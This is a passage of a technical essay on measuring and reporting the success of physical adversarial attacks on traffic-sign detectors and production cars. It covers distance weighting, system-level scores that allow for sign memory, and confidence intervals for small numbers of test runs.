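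Starting the approach farther away can also lower an attack's score. When Wu and colleagues drove from 20 m away towards a stop sign with a printed patch on it, the patch had no effect in the first 125 frames. A longer approach would have added frames in which the attack failed and lowered its success rate.

Bin width also affects the average if every bin gets equal weight. Jia's group used a single bin for the first 10 m, then 5 m bins. Combining Wang's first two bins in the same way changes RP2's average from 56.8% to 63.0% and FTE's from 47.5% to 42.4%, even though the frames are the same. If the bins differ in width, the average should weight each bin by its width.

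### How speed changes the weights

Pooling all the frames from a drive gives more weight to the places where the car spends more time:

pooled rate = Σ (frames in bin ÷ all frames) × success rate in bin

At a steady speed, each 5 m bin supplies a sixth of the frames from a 30 m approach. A car that brakes evenly and stops at the sign spends much longer in the nearest bins. With a deceleration of a, the last x metres take √(2x ÷ a) seconds, so they account for √(x ÷ 30) of the total time for a 30 m approach, whatever the deceleration. For the last 5 m, this share is √(5 ÷ 30), or 40.8%.

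| Distance | Share of frames at steady speed | Share of frames when braking evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| 5–10 m | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| 10–15 m | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| 15–20 m | 16.7% | 10.9% |
| 20–25 m | 16.7% | 9.6% |
| 25–30 m | 16.7% | 8.7% |

Applying the braking weights to Wang's rates gives about 47% for RP2, 84% for SIB and 59% for FTE. RP2 was nine points ahead of FTE at a steady speed and is now 12 points behind, although the signs, the detectors and the rate in each bin are the same.

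Waiting at the sign would widen the gap between FTE and RP2. Braking from 30 m at 3.4 m/s² takes 4.2 seconds, or 126 frames at 30 frames per second. If the car then stands still for two seconds with the camera running, it adds 60 frames from the nearest bin. If both attacks keep their average success rates for that bin, FTE's overall success rate rises to 69% and RP2's falls to 46%.

The ranking changes only because of the nearest bin, 0 to 5 m. Without those frames, RP2 scores 51% and FTE 39% under the braking weights, so RP2 is ahead again. A roadside sign may already be outside the picture at that distance, as with the 60° camera described earlier, so testers need to state the distance at which they stopped counting frames.

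Weighting also affects success rates calculated from photographs taken at fixed positions. In Eykholt and colleagues' 2017 test, five of the 15 positions were 5 feet from the sign and one was 40 feet away. The graffiti-sticker attack succeeded in one of five photographs from 5 feet, two of three from 10 feet, and all seven from farther away. Giving each of the seven distances equal weight raises the success rate from the published 67% to 84%.

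Which frames are included in the divisor can unintentionally change how much weight each distance gets. In a drive at 20 to 30 km/h, Jia's targeted attack, which turned a 40 km/h limit into a 60, succeeded in 92.87% of 645 frames. But in a separate test in similar sunshine, with the sign at the usual height of 1.5 m, it succeeded in only 54% of frames between 20 and 25 m and 3% between 25 and 30 m. Even if the attack succeeded in every frame within 20 m, its average over a 30 m drive at constant speed would be about 76%.

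The scoring formula explains part of the difference. For misclassification attacks, it leaves out frames in which the detector gets the clean sign wrong, and most of those were probably taken from far away. Dropping the farthest bin raises the maximum to 91%. The rest of the difference could come from the car slowing down near the sign or from differences between the tests.

Researchers still pool results from very different conditions. For example, Ma and colleagues reported an overall success rate of 83.3% for their false signs, as well as the separate rates for each sign and type of light described earlier.

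*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* reports a test of four classifiers on four photographs of a stickered sign, one from each distance. The undefended classifiers labelled the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 cases, and versions with a defence did so in 12. Glare in one photograph could therefore affect a quarter of the cases.

### What to report

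The basic result should be a table with one row for each distance bin, showing the clean and adversarial detection rates and the number of frames used to calculate each rate. The following invented example assumes five runs past each sign at 5 metres per second, filmed at 30 frames per second, which gives 150 frames per bin for each sign. The sign is out of the picture for most of the last 5 m, so the table starts at 5 m.

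| Distance | Clean sign found | Adversarial sign found | Plain hiding rate | Loss due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 150 of 150 (100%) | 135 of 150 (90%) | 10% | 10% |
| 10–15 m | 150 of 150 (100%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 20% | 20% |
| 15–20 m | 150 of 150 (100%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 40% | 40% |
| 20–25 m | 135 of 150 (90%) | 54 of 150 (36%) | 64% | 60% |
| 25–30 m | 90 of 150 (60%) | 18 of 150 (12%) | 88% | 80% |

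To give a single number in an abstract or headline, the tester can average the last column and write "an average loss of 42% between 5 and 30 m, with equal weight for each 5 m bin". Readers can then recalculate the average for another range or speed.

Published studies often leave out either the frame counts or the breakdown by distance. Eykholt and colleagues gave frame counts in 2018 without dividing them by distance, while Wang and colleagues gave rates for each distance without frame counts. Without the counts, a reader can't tell whether a 100% rate comes from 10 frames or 1,000, or calculate how uncertain the rate is.

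Testers can also publish a file with one line per frame, giving the run, the sign, the distance, the detector's output and its score. Anyone can then apply a different formula or set of bins without filming the signs again.

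## From frame scores to what the vehicle shows the driver

A pattern can hide a sign in nearly every frame of a drive without changing what the vehicle shows the driver. In a road test at 20 to 30 km/h, the hiding attack in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* succeeded in 96.48% of 824 frames. If the 29 frames where it failed were consecutive, they would last about a second at 30 frames per second. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four production cars they tested could store a sign after a one-second view.

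An attack succeeds at the system level if the vehicle shows the driver the wrong result when the sign matters, regardless of the detector's output for individual frames. A stop sign matters before the car reaches it, and a speed limit matters once the car has passed the sign.

### The first tests on production cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drove a production car round a test track in the Negev desert, past clean and adversarial speed-limit signs. They made several laps at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours and read the recognised limit from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the adversarial signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

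The 40% figure is for carefully selected signs. The researchers first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from 7 to 15 m away and ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to compute the patterns. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the clean sign. The researchers chose which of these to print partly by how noticeable the patterns were. They had initially estimated that fewer than 5% of signs would transfer to the car.

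The result also depends on the rule used to score the car's reactions. Wang and colleagues later counted a hiding attack as successful whenever the car failed to display the correct sign. The table compares the two rules.

| Car's reaction | Morgulis | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the correct limit | Failure | Failure |
| Reports the limit the attacker chose | Success | Success |
| Does not react | Failure | Success |
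| Recognition freezes for about a minute | Success | Success |

Morgulis and colleagues reasoned that ignoring an altered sign is a valid defence. That makes sense for an attack meant to cause misclassification, as theirs was, but a driver who relies on the display still sees no speed limit. They had not expected the freezes and could not find the cause without access to the software.

In 2022, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* tested two altered 40 km/h signs on a new car that recognised only speed limits. One sign carried a hiding attack and the other an untargeted misclassification attack. The car displayed the limit after passing an ordinary sign, but did not display 40 after passing either altered one. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier tests of this kind tried each attack only once.

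### Why a simulated car still stopped

A self-driving car can also stop for a stop sign that its detector often misses. In the 2023 study described earlier, Wang and colleagues fed detection rates from outdoor footage into a simulated car with a tracker, route planning and braking. They tested five combinations of published attack and detector. The attacks' success rates, averaged over the car's approach to the sign, ranged from 5% to 71%. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in cases where it stopped for a clean sign.

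The tracker explains this result. With Baidu Apollo's settings, it starts following a sign after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. In the case the researchers describe, the SIB attack on YOLOv3, the car needed about 15 m to brake from 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 m, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. If each frame has an independent 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all of any given six frames is less than one in a million. This SIB print was much weaker than the version the group tested in 2025.

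The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the critical stretch, from the first detection of a clean sign to the last chance to brake. The table shows the results for RP2 on YOLOv2 at 25 mph.

| Version of RP2 | Success rate, 4–45 m | Success rate in the critical stretch | Runs across the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Sign sizes weighted as a moving car sees them | 74.2% | 54.7% | 9 of 10 |
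| Sign sizes limited to the critical stretch | 78.6% | 67.1% | 10 of 10 |
| Both changes | 87.8% | 84.6% | 10 of 10 |

The second print's overall average was only three points higher than the first's, but the number of violations rose from none to nine. The first two prints would seem almost equally dangerous from the overall averages alone.

The car's settings can change the outcome too. At 35 mph, the original FTE print caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s², but it caused violations in two of ten runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², violations rose to five in ten runs when the tracker used the settings from Autoware.AI, another self-driving system, and dropped a sign after five misses.

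The simulated misses were independent from frame to frame. On a real road, a reflection or a particular viewing distance can cause many misses in a row, so a real tracker might lose the sign more often than the simulated one did.

### Four production cars in a rooftop car park

In their 2025 study, Wang and colleagues moved from simulation to production cars. They listed five models (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson) but tested four of them, without saying which one they left out. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five combinations of car and sign type to attack.

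The researchers rebuilt three hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and computed each on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, which gave them six patterns to print for each sign type. Testing the six patterns on five car functions made 30 combinations, all of them transfer tests.

On the rooftop car park described earlier, each car passed each sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 m away, in sunlight of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. The researchers judged the result by whether the car's display showed the stop sign before the car passed it, or the speed limit as the car passed.

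All the cars recognised the clean signs every time. Only two of the 30 combinations hid a sign, both on the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both types. One was RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was SIB computed on YOLOv5. Each worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never did, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. Three runs are few, but this rate is far below the transfer rates reported in the original papers, which were 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%.

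The published rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE had by far the highest rate but fooled none of the cars, while RP2 had the lowest and fooled one completely. Even on that car, none of the patterns hid the speed-limit sign.

The researchers estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted the sales of all five brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that one model represents everything a brand sells. The figure therefore measures the brands' market share and is weak evidence about their other cars.

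### How the researchers found the memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues ran the memory experiment mentioned earlier. They placed an ordinary sign in view of each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it, and drove past the spot 20, 40 or 60 seconds later.

If a car stored a detected sign, it would display a stop sign until it passed the sign's location, but a speed limit only after passing it. Three of the four cars did this in every trial, even after 60 seconds. An ordinary tracker could not explain the result, because it typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds.

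The researchers called this spatial memorisation, because the car stores the sign's type and position and discards them after passing that position. The table compares this behaviour with the results of the attacks.

| Car and sign type | Remembered a hidden sign | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
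| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory is at most part of the explanation. Car 1 had no memory that lasted 20 seconds, yet it resisted all six patterns, while the only car the attacks fooled had a memory. The patterns may not have transferred to Car 1's model. The scoring rule may also have helped Car 1, because an attack could count as failed if the car displayed the stop sign at any point before passing it.

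The experiment also doesn't establish the minimum time a car needs to memorise a sign, which might be only a tenth of a second. The cars were standing still, and a sign that grows and drifts across the picture could take longer to store.

### Two scores that allow for memory

Few researchers can borrow four cars, so Wang and colleagues devised a way to estimate system-level success from frame success rates. They divide the approach into chances to memorise the sign, each lasting as long as the car needs to store it:

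number of chances = distance ÷ (speed × memorising time)

A hiding attack has to succeed every time the car could detect the sign, because a single failure lets the car store it, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attack always fails during one half of an approach and always succeeds during the other. Its frame success rate is 50%, but at the system level it would always fail as a hiding attack and always succeed as an appearing attack.

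With n distance bins of equal length and success rates f₁ to fₙ, the scores are:

hiding score = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

appearing score = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

Here k is the number of chances in one bin, which is the bin length divided by the product of speed and memorising time. The paper calls the hiding score SysHA and the appearing score SysAA. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, the hiding score is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the appearing score is about 97%.

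The RP2 rates given earlier for six 5 m bins make a fuller example. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a car crosses a bin in 0.373 seconds. If memorising takes one second, each bin holds 0.373 of a chance:

hiding score = (0.418 × 0.100 × 0.238 × 0.654 × 0.999 × 1)^0.373 = 0.0065^0.373 = 15%

If memorising takes half a second, the exponent doubles to 0.746 and the score falls to 2%. The next table shows the same calculation at other speeds.

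| Speed | Memorising takes 1 second | Memorising takes 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 11% | 1% |
| 30 mph | 15% | 2% |
| 35 mph | 20% | 4% |

The average frame success rate is 56.8% in every row. The paper reports a score of 6.6% for RP2, averaged over these three speeds and 20 memorising times from 0.05 to 1 second. Applying the formula directly to the same 60 combinations gives about 5%. The paper's figure is probably higher because the researchers average the rates of neighbouring bins when one chance covers several of them.

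One advantage of the hiding score over the average is that adding distances at which the detector cannot see any sign doesn't raise it. The attack always succeeds in those bins, so each one multiplies the score by one. Extending the RP2 test from 30 to 45 m raises its average, as calculated earlier, but leaves its hiding score unchanged.

### Hiding and appearing attacks change places

Wang and colleagues calculated both scores for the hiding and appearing attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing*. The transfer figures are averages over six newer or different detectors.

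| Attack and type of test | Frame success rate | System-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Appearing, white-box | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Hiding, transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Appearing, transfer | 31.7% | 64.2% |

In the white-box test, the hiding attack was three times as successful as the appearing attack by frame score, but about half as successful by system-level score. When UC Irvine (2025) announced the study, Wang said that the cars' memory makes it harder to make a sign disappear.

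The appearing score soon reaches 100%, so it is a poor way to compare strong attacks. Zhao's group had designed appearing posters with separate patterns for short and long distances. When Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2, the frame success rate at 0–25 m rose from 67.6% to 82.8%, but the appearing score rose only from 98.2% to 100%. They concluded that the design had almost no benefit at system level.

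A car can detect a false sign too late for it to affect the driving. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, their own false stop sign made the car stop in ten of ten runs, and the older poster from *Seeing isn't Believing* in none. Outdoors, YOLOv3 detected their poster from as far as 30 m but the older one only from about 15 m, although the older pattern had been made for YOLOv3. The older attack's high appearing score is therefore a poor guide to whether it would cause braking. A design that extends the detection range could matter a great deal for whether the car brakes.

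The 2025 car tests by Wang's group covered only hiding attacks. Later that year, Ma and colleagues tested appearing attacks on production cars. They drove two cars past posters designed to look like ordinary graphics to people but make the software report a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign. The posters stood in front of the car or off to one side. Each car made ten passes per scenario while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. The false sign appeared in 97% of passes.

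This fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier at system level, but does not isolate the effect of memory. The 5 km/h poster had already succeeded in 97.7% of frames on a sunny day against the detector it was made for, so it might have done nearly as well on a car with no memory. The two studies also used different patterns. A better test would use an appearing attack with a low frame success rate, where memory should make the most difference. Ma and colleagues had such a poster, a false stop sign that succeeded in 47.8% of frames at night. They suggested that memory could raise this rate to 100% at system level, but they tested the cars only on a sunny afternoon.

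### What the scores assume

Multiplying success rates assumes that success at one distance is independent of success at another. In a real run, the same cloud, reflection or dirty windscreen may affect several bins. The next table shows how much this matters when one chance covers exactly one 5 m bin, as it does at 30 mph if memorising takes 0.37 seconds. It treats each bin's rate as the share of runs in which the attack succeeds there.

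| Attack | Failures independent | Failures in the same runs | Failures spread over as many runs as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 0.7% | 10% | 0% |
| SIB | 39% | 57% | 22% |
| FTE | 0.1% | 3% | 0% |

If failures coincide, system-level success can be as high as the success rate in the worst bin. For RP2, that is 10%, about 15 times the score calculated by assuming that failures are independent. All three calculations use the same frame-level success rates, so those rates alone are not enough to determine which calculation is right.

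The scores also use the share of frames as a probability. RP2's 10% between 5 and 10 m could mean that it hid the sign throughout that stretch in one run out of ten, or that it hid the sign for a tenth of the stretch in every run. In the second case, the car would have had a good view of the sign each time.

How the car stores signs matters just as much. Suppose the car has 30 frames in which to detect a sign, and the attack has a 90% probability of hiding it in each frame, independently of the others. If the car stores the sign after one detection, the attack succeeds only 0.9³⁰, or 4%, of the time. If the car needs 30 detections in a row, the attack almost always succeeds. The formula gives 90% in both cases.

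A tester with complete video runs can avoid some of these assumptions by measuring the longest unbroken series of detections in each run. For example, a 30 m approach at 30 mph gives 67 frames at 30 frames per second. If the longest series is 19 frames, the detector detected the sign continuously for 0.63 seconds. The attack would fail on a car that memorises a sign in half a second and succeed on one that needs a full second. Repeating this for every run gives a system-level rate without multiplying anything. The tester still has to assume a memorising time and a rule for storing signs, and should publish the result for several choices of each.

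For a stop sign, the hiding score also doesn't account for whether the driver or the car would have had time to stop. SIB's score at 25 mph is 66% over the full 30 m if memorising takes one second, and most of its failures are close to the sign. An automated car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 15 m to stop from 25 mph. For the part of the approach beyond that distance, the formula gives SIB a score of more than 99%. A car could therefore display the stop sign too late to stop at the line, and the attack would still be scored as a failure.

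### Why failure at 5 mph does not settle the matter

Judging by the scores, the car-park tests appear to have been unusually hard for hiding attacks. The next table applies the formula to a 50 m approach, assuming memorising takes one second.

| | 5 mph | 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to memorise the sign | 22.4 | 3.7 |
| System-level success of a hiding attack that wins 90% of chances | 9% | 68% |
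| System-level success of an appearing attack that wins 10% of chances | 91% | 32% |

A hiding pattern that usually fails at 5 mph could therefore succeed in most approaches at 30 mph. An appearing pattern would be more likely to work in the slow test. The 28 failed combinations might include some that would have worked on a road.

The two successful patterns must have been very effective against that car. By the same calculation, a pattern that hid the sign at 90% of the car's opportunities to detect it would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping it hidden throughout all three slow approaches.

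Driving speed also weakens one argument that memory is important. When Wang and colleagues applied the hiding score to the transfer tests on six detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. They considered this similar to the 6.67% on production cars and took it as evidence that memory could be a major cause of the low rate. But they calculated the scores for 25 to 35 mph, and the cars drove at 5 mph. At 5 mph, with a memorising time of one second, the formula gives a score of almost zero for the six detectors' average rates. On the cars, two patterns always worked and 28 never did, which looks more like a result of differences in how well each pattern transferred to each car.

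Testing the same patterns on the same car at 5, 15 and 30 mph would help distinguish between the two explanations. If memory is the main obstacle, hiding attacks should work better as speed rises. If the patterns do not transfer to the car's model, they should fail at every speed. The faster runs need a closed track like the one Morgulis and colleagues used.

### Keeping one run from affecting the next

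A car's memory can spoil a test if the tester abandons a run before the car passes the sign. Suppose the car approaches a clean stop sign, the driver turns back at 20 m, and an assistant replaces the sign with an adversarial one. The car may still have the clean sign in memory a minute later and display it on the next approach, so the hiding attack appears to fail. In a test of an appearing attack, a false sign left over from an abandoned run could make a failed attack appear to succeed.

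Ma and colleagues moved the car away from the site after each pass and made sure its memory was clear before the next one. A tester can check this by driving past the bare pole and confirming that no sign appears on the display. Signs should stay covered while the car is turning round or waiting nearby, since the car may store a sign it sees for only one second.

Tests of speed limit signs need an extra precaution, because if the display still shows 25 mph from the previous pass, the tester cannot tell whether the car has read the next 25 mph sign. Driving past an ordinary sign with a different limit before each run solves this, provided the car recognises that sign and updates the display.

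The tester should film the display and the road together, so that anyone can check where the car was when a sign appeared on the display. For a stop sign, the distance at which it first appears is more useful than whether it appears at all. An attack that makes the sign appear at 8 m instead of 40 m has failed under the rule Wang's group used, but at 30 mph it leaves the driver about 0.6 seconds before reaching the sign.

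## How many runs a result needs

The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues tested outdoors hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 146 of 230 frames, or 63.5%. A second drive past the same sign would give a somewhat different figure. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The standard formula for a success rate p from n trials is:

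interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% confidence interval for 146 successes in 230 trials is 57% to 70%. That would be precise for a field test, but the formula assumes the trials are independent, and these were all frames from one video lasting several seconds.

### Frames from one run resemble each other

Frames from one run share the same print, sky conditions and path along the road, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. People who build traffic sign datasets already allow for this. Ruhr University Bochum's GTSRB dataset, the standard German collection, groups its training images into tracks of 30 pictures of one physical sign. In the Slovenian collection in *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019), no physical sign appears in both the training and test sets.

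Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when someone counts repeated measurements of one thing as if they were measurements of many. The usual correction comes from fields such as education, where students in the same class tend to get similar results. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of frames = number of frames ÷ design effect

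The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames in a run and ρ is the within-run correlation. ρ is 0 when frames from the same run are no more alike than frames from different runs, and 1 when every frame in a run gives the same result. With 230 frames and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 229 × 0.3 = 69.7, so the run gives about as much information as 230 ÷ 69.7, or roughly three, independent frames.

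The next table applies the formula to the 230-frame video. The last column shows the standard deviation, which is how much a single run's score would typically differ from the long-run average.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of frames | Typical error of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 230 | 3 points |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 70 | 6 points |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 18 | 11 points |
| 0.2 | 46.8 | 5 | 22 points |
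| 0.3 | 69.7 | 3 | 27 points |

Two successes in three independent trials are consistent with any true rate from 9% to 99%, so at a correlation of 0.3 the video gives very little information about the long-run rate. A faster camera would not help, because filming the same approach at twice the frame rate would give 460 frames but raise the effective number only from 3.30 to 3.32.

Nobody has measured the correlation for this video, so 0.3 is only an assumption. It is fairly high compared with education and health research, where most values are between 0 and 0.2. But even a low correlation matters when each run has hundreds of frames. US health statisticians withhold a percentage if its effective sample size is below 30, according to slides published by FCSM, the US government's committee on statistical methods. The percentage from the stop sign video would meet this threshold only if the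 correlation were below 0.03.

### Only more runs show how much runs differ

*Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines ρ as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups, which here are runs. A single video therefore gives no information about ρ.

Some of the similarity between frames doesn't increase the number of runs needed. In the sticker video, the detector found the sign most often as the sign moved out of view. If that happened at the same point on every approach, the successes and failures would come in long streaks, but every run would get nearly the same score.

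The harmful causes of error are those that last for a whole run and change before the next. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, draws a similar distinction between errors caused by rain, which can be independent from one moment to the next, and errors caused by a reflective surface, which keep recurring while the surface is in view. Glare on a glossy print would cause recurring errors of the second kind.

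There is some evidence that success rates can differ a lot between runs. The success rate of Eykholt's appearing attack ranged from 25% to 79% across separate videos, and the researchers attributed the differences to the size of the stickers, their surroundings and the movement of the camera. Because the set-ups differed, repeated runs past one fixed sign would probably vary less.

The simplest remedy is to give each run one score and treat the runs as the data:

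interval = average run score ± t × s ÷ √(number of runs)

Here s is the standard deviation of the run scores. The multiplier t, which allows for having few runs, is 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for 20. The table shows the margin of error for runs that differ a little (s = 10 points) and a lot (s = 27 points, which matches a correlation of 0.3 in the 230-frame video).

| Runs | Margin if s = 10 points | Margin if s = 27 points |
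|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±25 points | ±67 points |
| 5 | ±12 points | ±34 points |
| 10 | ±7 points | ±19 points |
| 20 | ±5 points | ±13 points |
| 30 | ±4 points | ±10 points |

Statistical software also offers "clustered" standard errors, which keep every frame but widen the interval to allow for correlation between frames from the same run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for tests of language models that ask several questions about one text. But they are unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), which measures cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Few outdoor sign tests have even 11 runs per sign, so scoring each run separately is safer.

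The formula with t also fails when nearly all the run scores are close to 0% or 100%. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* recommends other methods in that case. A test on a production car nearly always needs one of these methods because each run has only two possible results.

### Exact intervals for a few runs

If an attack fails in all three runs, the standard formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that three runs had proved the attack can never work. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, call this "clearly not right". They tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with a known true rate. Even with 100 observations, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

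The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, works with any number of runs. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a result this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance. For no successes in three runs:

(1 − p)³ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/3) = 71%

An attack that works 71% of the time would therefore fail every run in one in 40 three-run tests. For three successes in three runs, the lower limit comes from p³ = 0.025, so the true rate could be as low as 29%.

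The Wilson interval is a common alternative. It is narrower because it is designed to contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, while the exact interval is guaranteed to contain it at least 95% of the time. The table shows the highest true rate that is consistent with a test with no successes. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives the lowest true rate that is consistent with a test with no failures.

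| Runs, all failures | Exact upper limit | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 79% |
| 3 | 71% | 56% |
| 5 | 52% | 43% |
| 10 | 31% | 28% |
| 20 | 17% | 16% |
| 30 | 12% | 11% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or a Bayesian method because the exact interval is wider than necessary. The extra width is reasonable for a safety claim, and the exact and Wilson intervals hardly differ from about 20 runs upward. Either takes one line of code in SciPy, a free Python library. Mixed results leave more uncertainty than unanimous ones. For example, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robotics study with ten trials per result, reports a Wilson interval of 24% to 76% for five successes in ten.

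### Three runs per sign on four cars

In the car-park tests by Wang and colleagues, all three runs gave the same result for each of the 30 combinations of pattern and car function. The researchers wrote that they could not calculate statistical significance for individual combinations, because the usual tests divide by the standard deviation, which was zero. An exact confidence interval doesn't need a standard deviation, and it puts the true success rate between 0% and 71% for each of the 28 failed combinations and between 29% and 100% for each of the two successful ones.

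The researchers had a good argument for expecting more runs to give the same results. A car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach, so by the earlier calculation for 5 mph, an attack that hides the sign on 90% of those chances succeeds in only about one run out of ten. To succeed in nine out of ten, it would have to hide the sign on 99.5% of them. Only patterns between those two rates would give mixed results. Most patterns would either fail almost every time or work almost every time, and three runs are usually enough to tell which.

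The testers also had little choice but to do fewer than 30 runs per sign, because the light would have changed long before they finished. At their pace, 30 runs past each of the 14 signs would have taken about 20 hours, or seven of their three-hour afternoons. Earlier researchers had tried each attack on a car only once, and a single success is consistent with a true success rate as low as 2.5%.

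There is strong evidence that the two successful patterns had a real effect. Three misses with the pattern and three detections without it would be weak evidence alone, because chance would produce a split this complete one time in ten. But the cars also displayed the sign in all 15 runs with clean signs and all 84 runs with the other patterns. Even if a car missed an ordinary sign one time in 20, it would miss three in a row only once in 8,000 tries.

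It is much less certain how often the patterns would work on another day. The argument about many chances assumes that the chances are independent, but they share a print and a position of the sun. All three runs also used the same narrow range of light. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes how misleading one session can be. A robot folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone rearranged the laboratory, the same robot with the same software failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions. Chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in 500.

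Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, which gives an exact confidence interval of about 1% to 22% for the success rate. That interval assumes the combinations were independent, but both successes were on the stop-sign function of one car. Counting all 90 runs separately would narrow the interval to between 2% and 14% without adding any cars or patterns. If each car is counted once instead, at least one pattern worked on one of the four cars, which gives an interval of 1% to 81%. Even that interval assumes the cars were typical, and the researchers tested cars they could borrow or rent.

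Wang and colleagues called the overall rate of 6.67% significant, with p < 0.02, but did not say what rate they compared it with. The p-value is consistent with comparing the rate with zero and treating all 90 runs as separate trials, since three of the four tests they named then give values between 0.01 and 0.02. If the 30 combinations are treated as the trials instead, one of those tests, the t-test, gives 0.16. Neither value matters much, because one genuine success shows that the rate is above zero.

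Their main claim was that attacks succeed much less often on production cars than the 51.6% average in the original papers. If the true rate were 51.6% and the combinations were independent, the chance of two or fewer successes in 30 would be about two in ten million. The combinations share cars and patterns, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, but the gap is large enough to make the claim convincing for these four cars.

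### Sixteen answers from four photographs

A small number of photographs can look like a larger sample when several models process them. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* tests four classifiers on four photographs of a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars on it, taken from 76, 203, 292 and 458 cm. Its defence, LAMDA, uses written descriptions of signs to train the networks. The classifiers gave 6 correct answers out of 16 without LAMDA and 12 out of 16 with it.

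If all 32 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. But the answers came from the same four photographs, so there were only four separate trials.

Four photographs were too few for any result to be convincing, even if the LAMDA versions had done better on every one. If the defence made no difference, the two versions would be equally likely to win on each photograph, and one of them would win all four in 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%, of tests. A score of 16 against 0 would not lower that figure.

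All four photographs also showed the same print on the same sign, so the test can't establish how another print would perform. The researchers reported no photographs of the clean sign from the same positions and no light readings. They trained one model for each combination of nine settings, four networks and two sets of signs (72 in all), so luck in training could also account for part of the gap.

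The digital results suggest that the true benefit is smaller. Against the same kind of attack on stored images, LAMDA raised accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the network and the set of signs. An 8-point gain would mean about one extra correct answer in 16, but there were six in the physical test.

The test shows that networks trained with LAMDA can correctly classify a sign with a real printed patch in photographs where ordinary networks fail. This is useful to know before paying for a larger trial, but it is too little evidence to support the claim that the defence doubles accuracy on real signs.

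### A plan for one afternoon

A tester can run a longer test in changing light by filming clean and adversarial signs in short, randomly ordered blocks, which engineers call randomised blocks. NIST's *Randomized block designs*, in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, lists the time of day among the nuisances that a block can remove and gives the rule "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot."

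The following invented example has four blocks, run over an afternoon as the light gradually gets worse. Each figure is the share of frames in which the detector found the sign.

| Block | Clean sign | Adversarial sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 41% | 57 points |
| 2 | 94% | 30% | 64 points |
| 3 | 81% | 27% | 54 points |
| 4 | 71% | 10% | 61 points |
| Average | 86% | 27% | 59 points |

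If the tester ignores the blocks and compares the two averages, the margin of error is ±22 points, because the changing light makes both columns vary. Applying the formula with t to the four differences reduces the margin to ±7 points, because the light affected both signs in each block and its effect largely cancels out in the subtraction.

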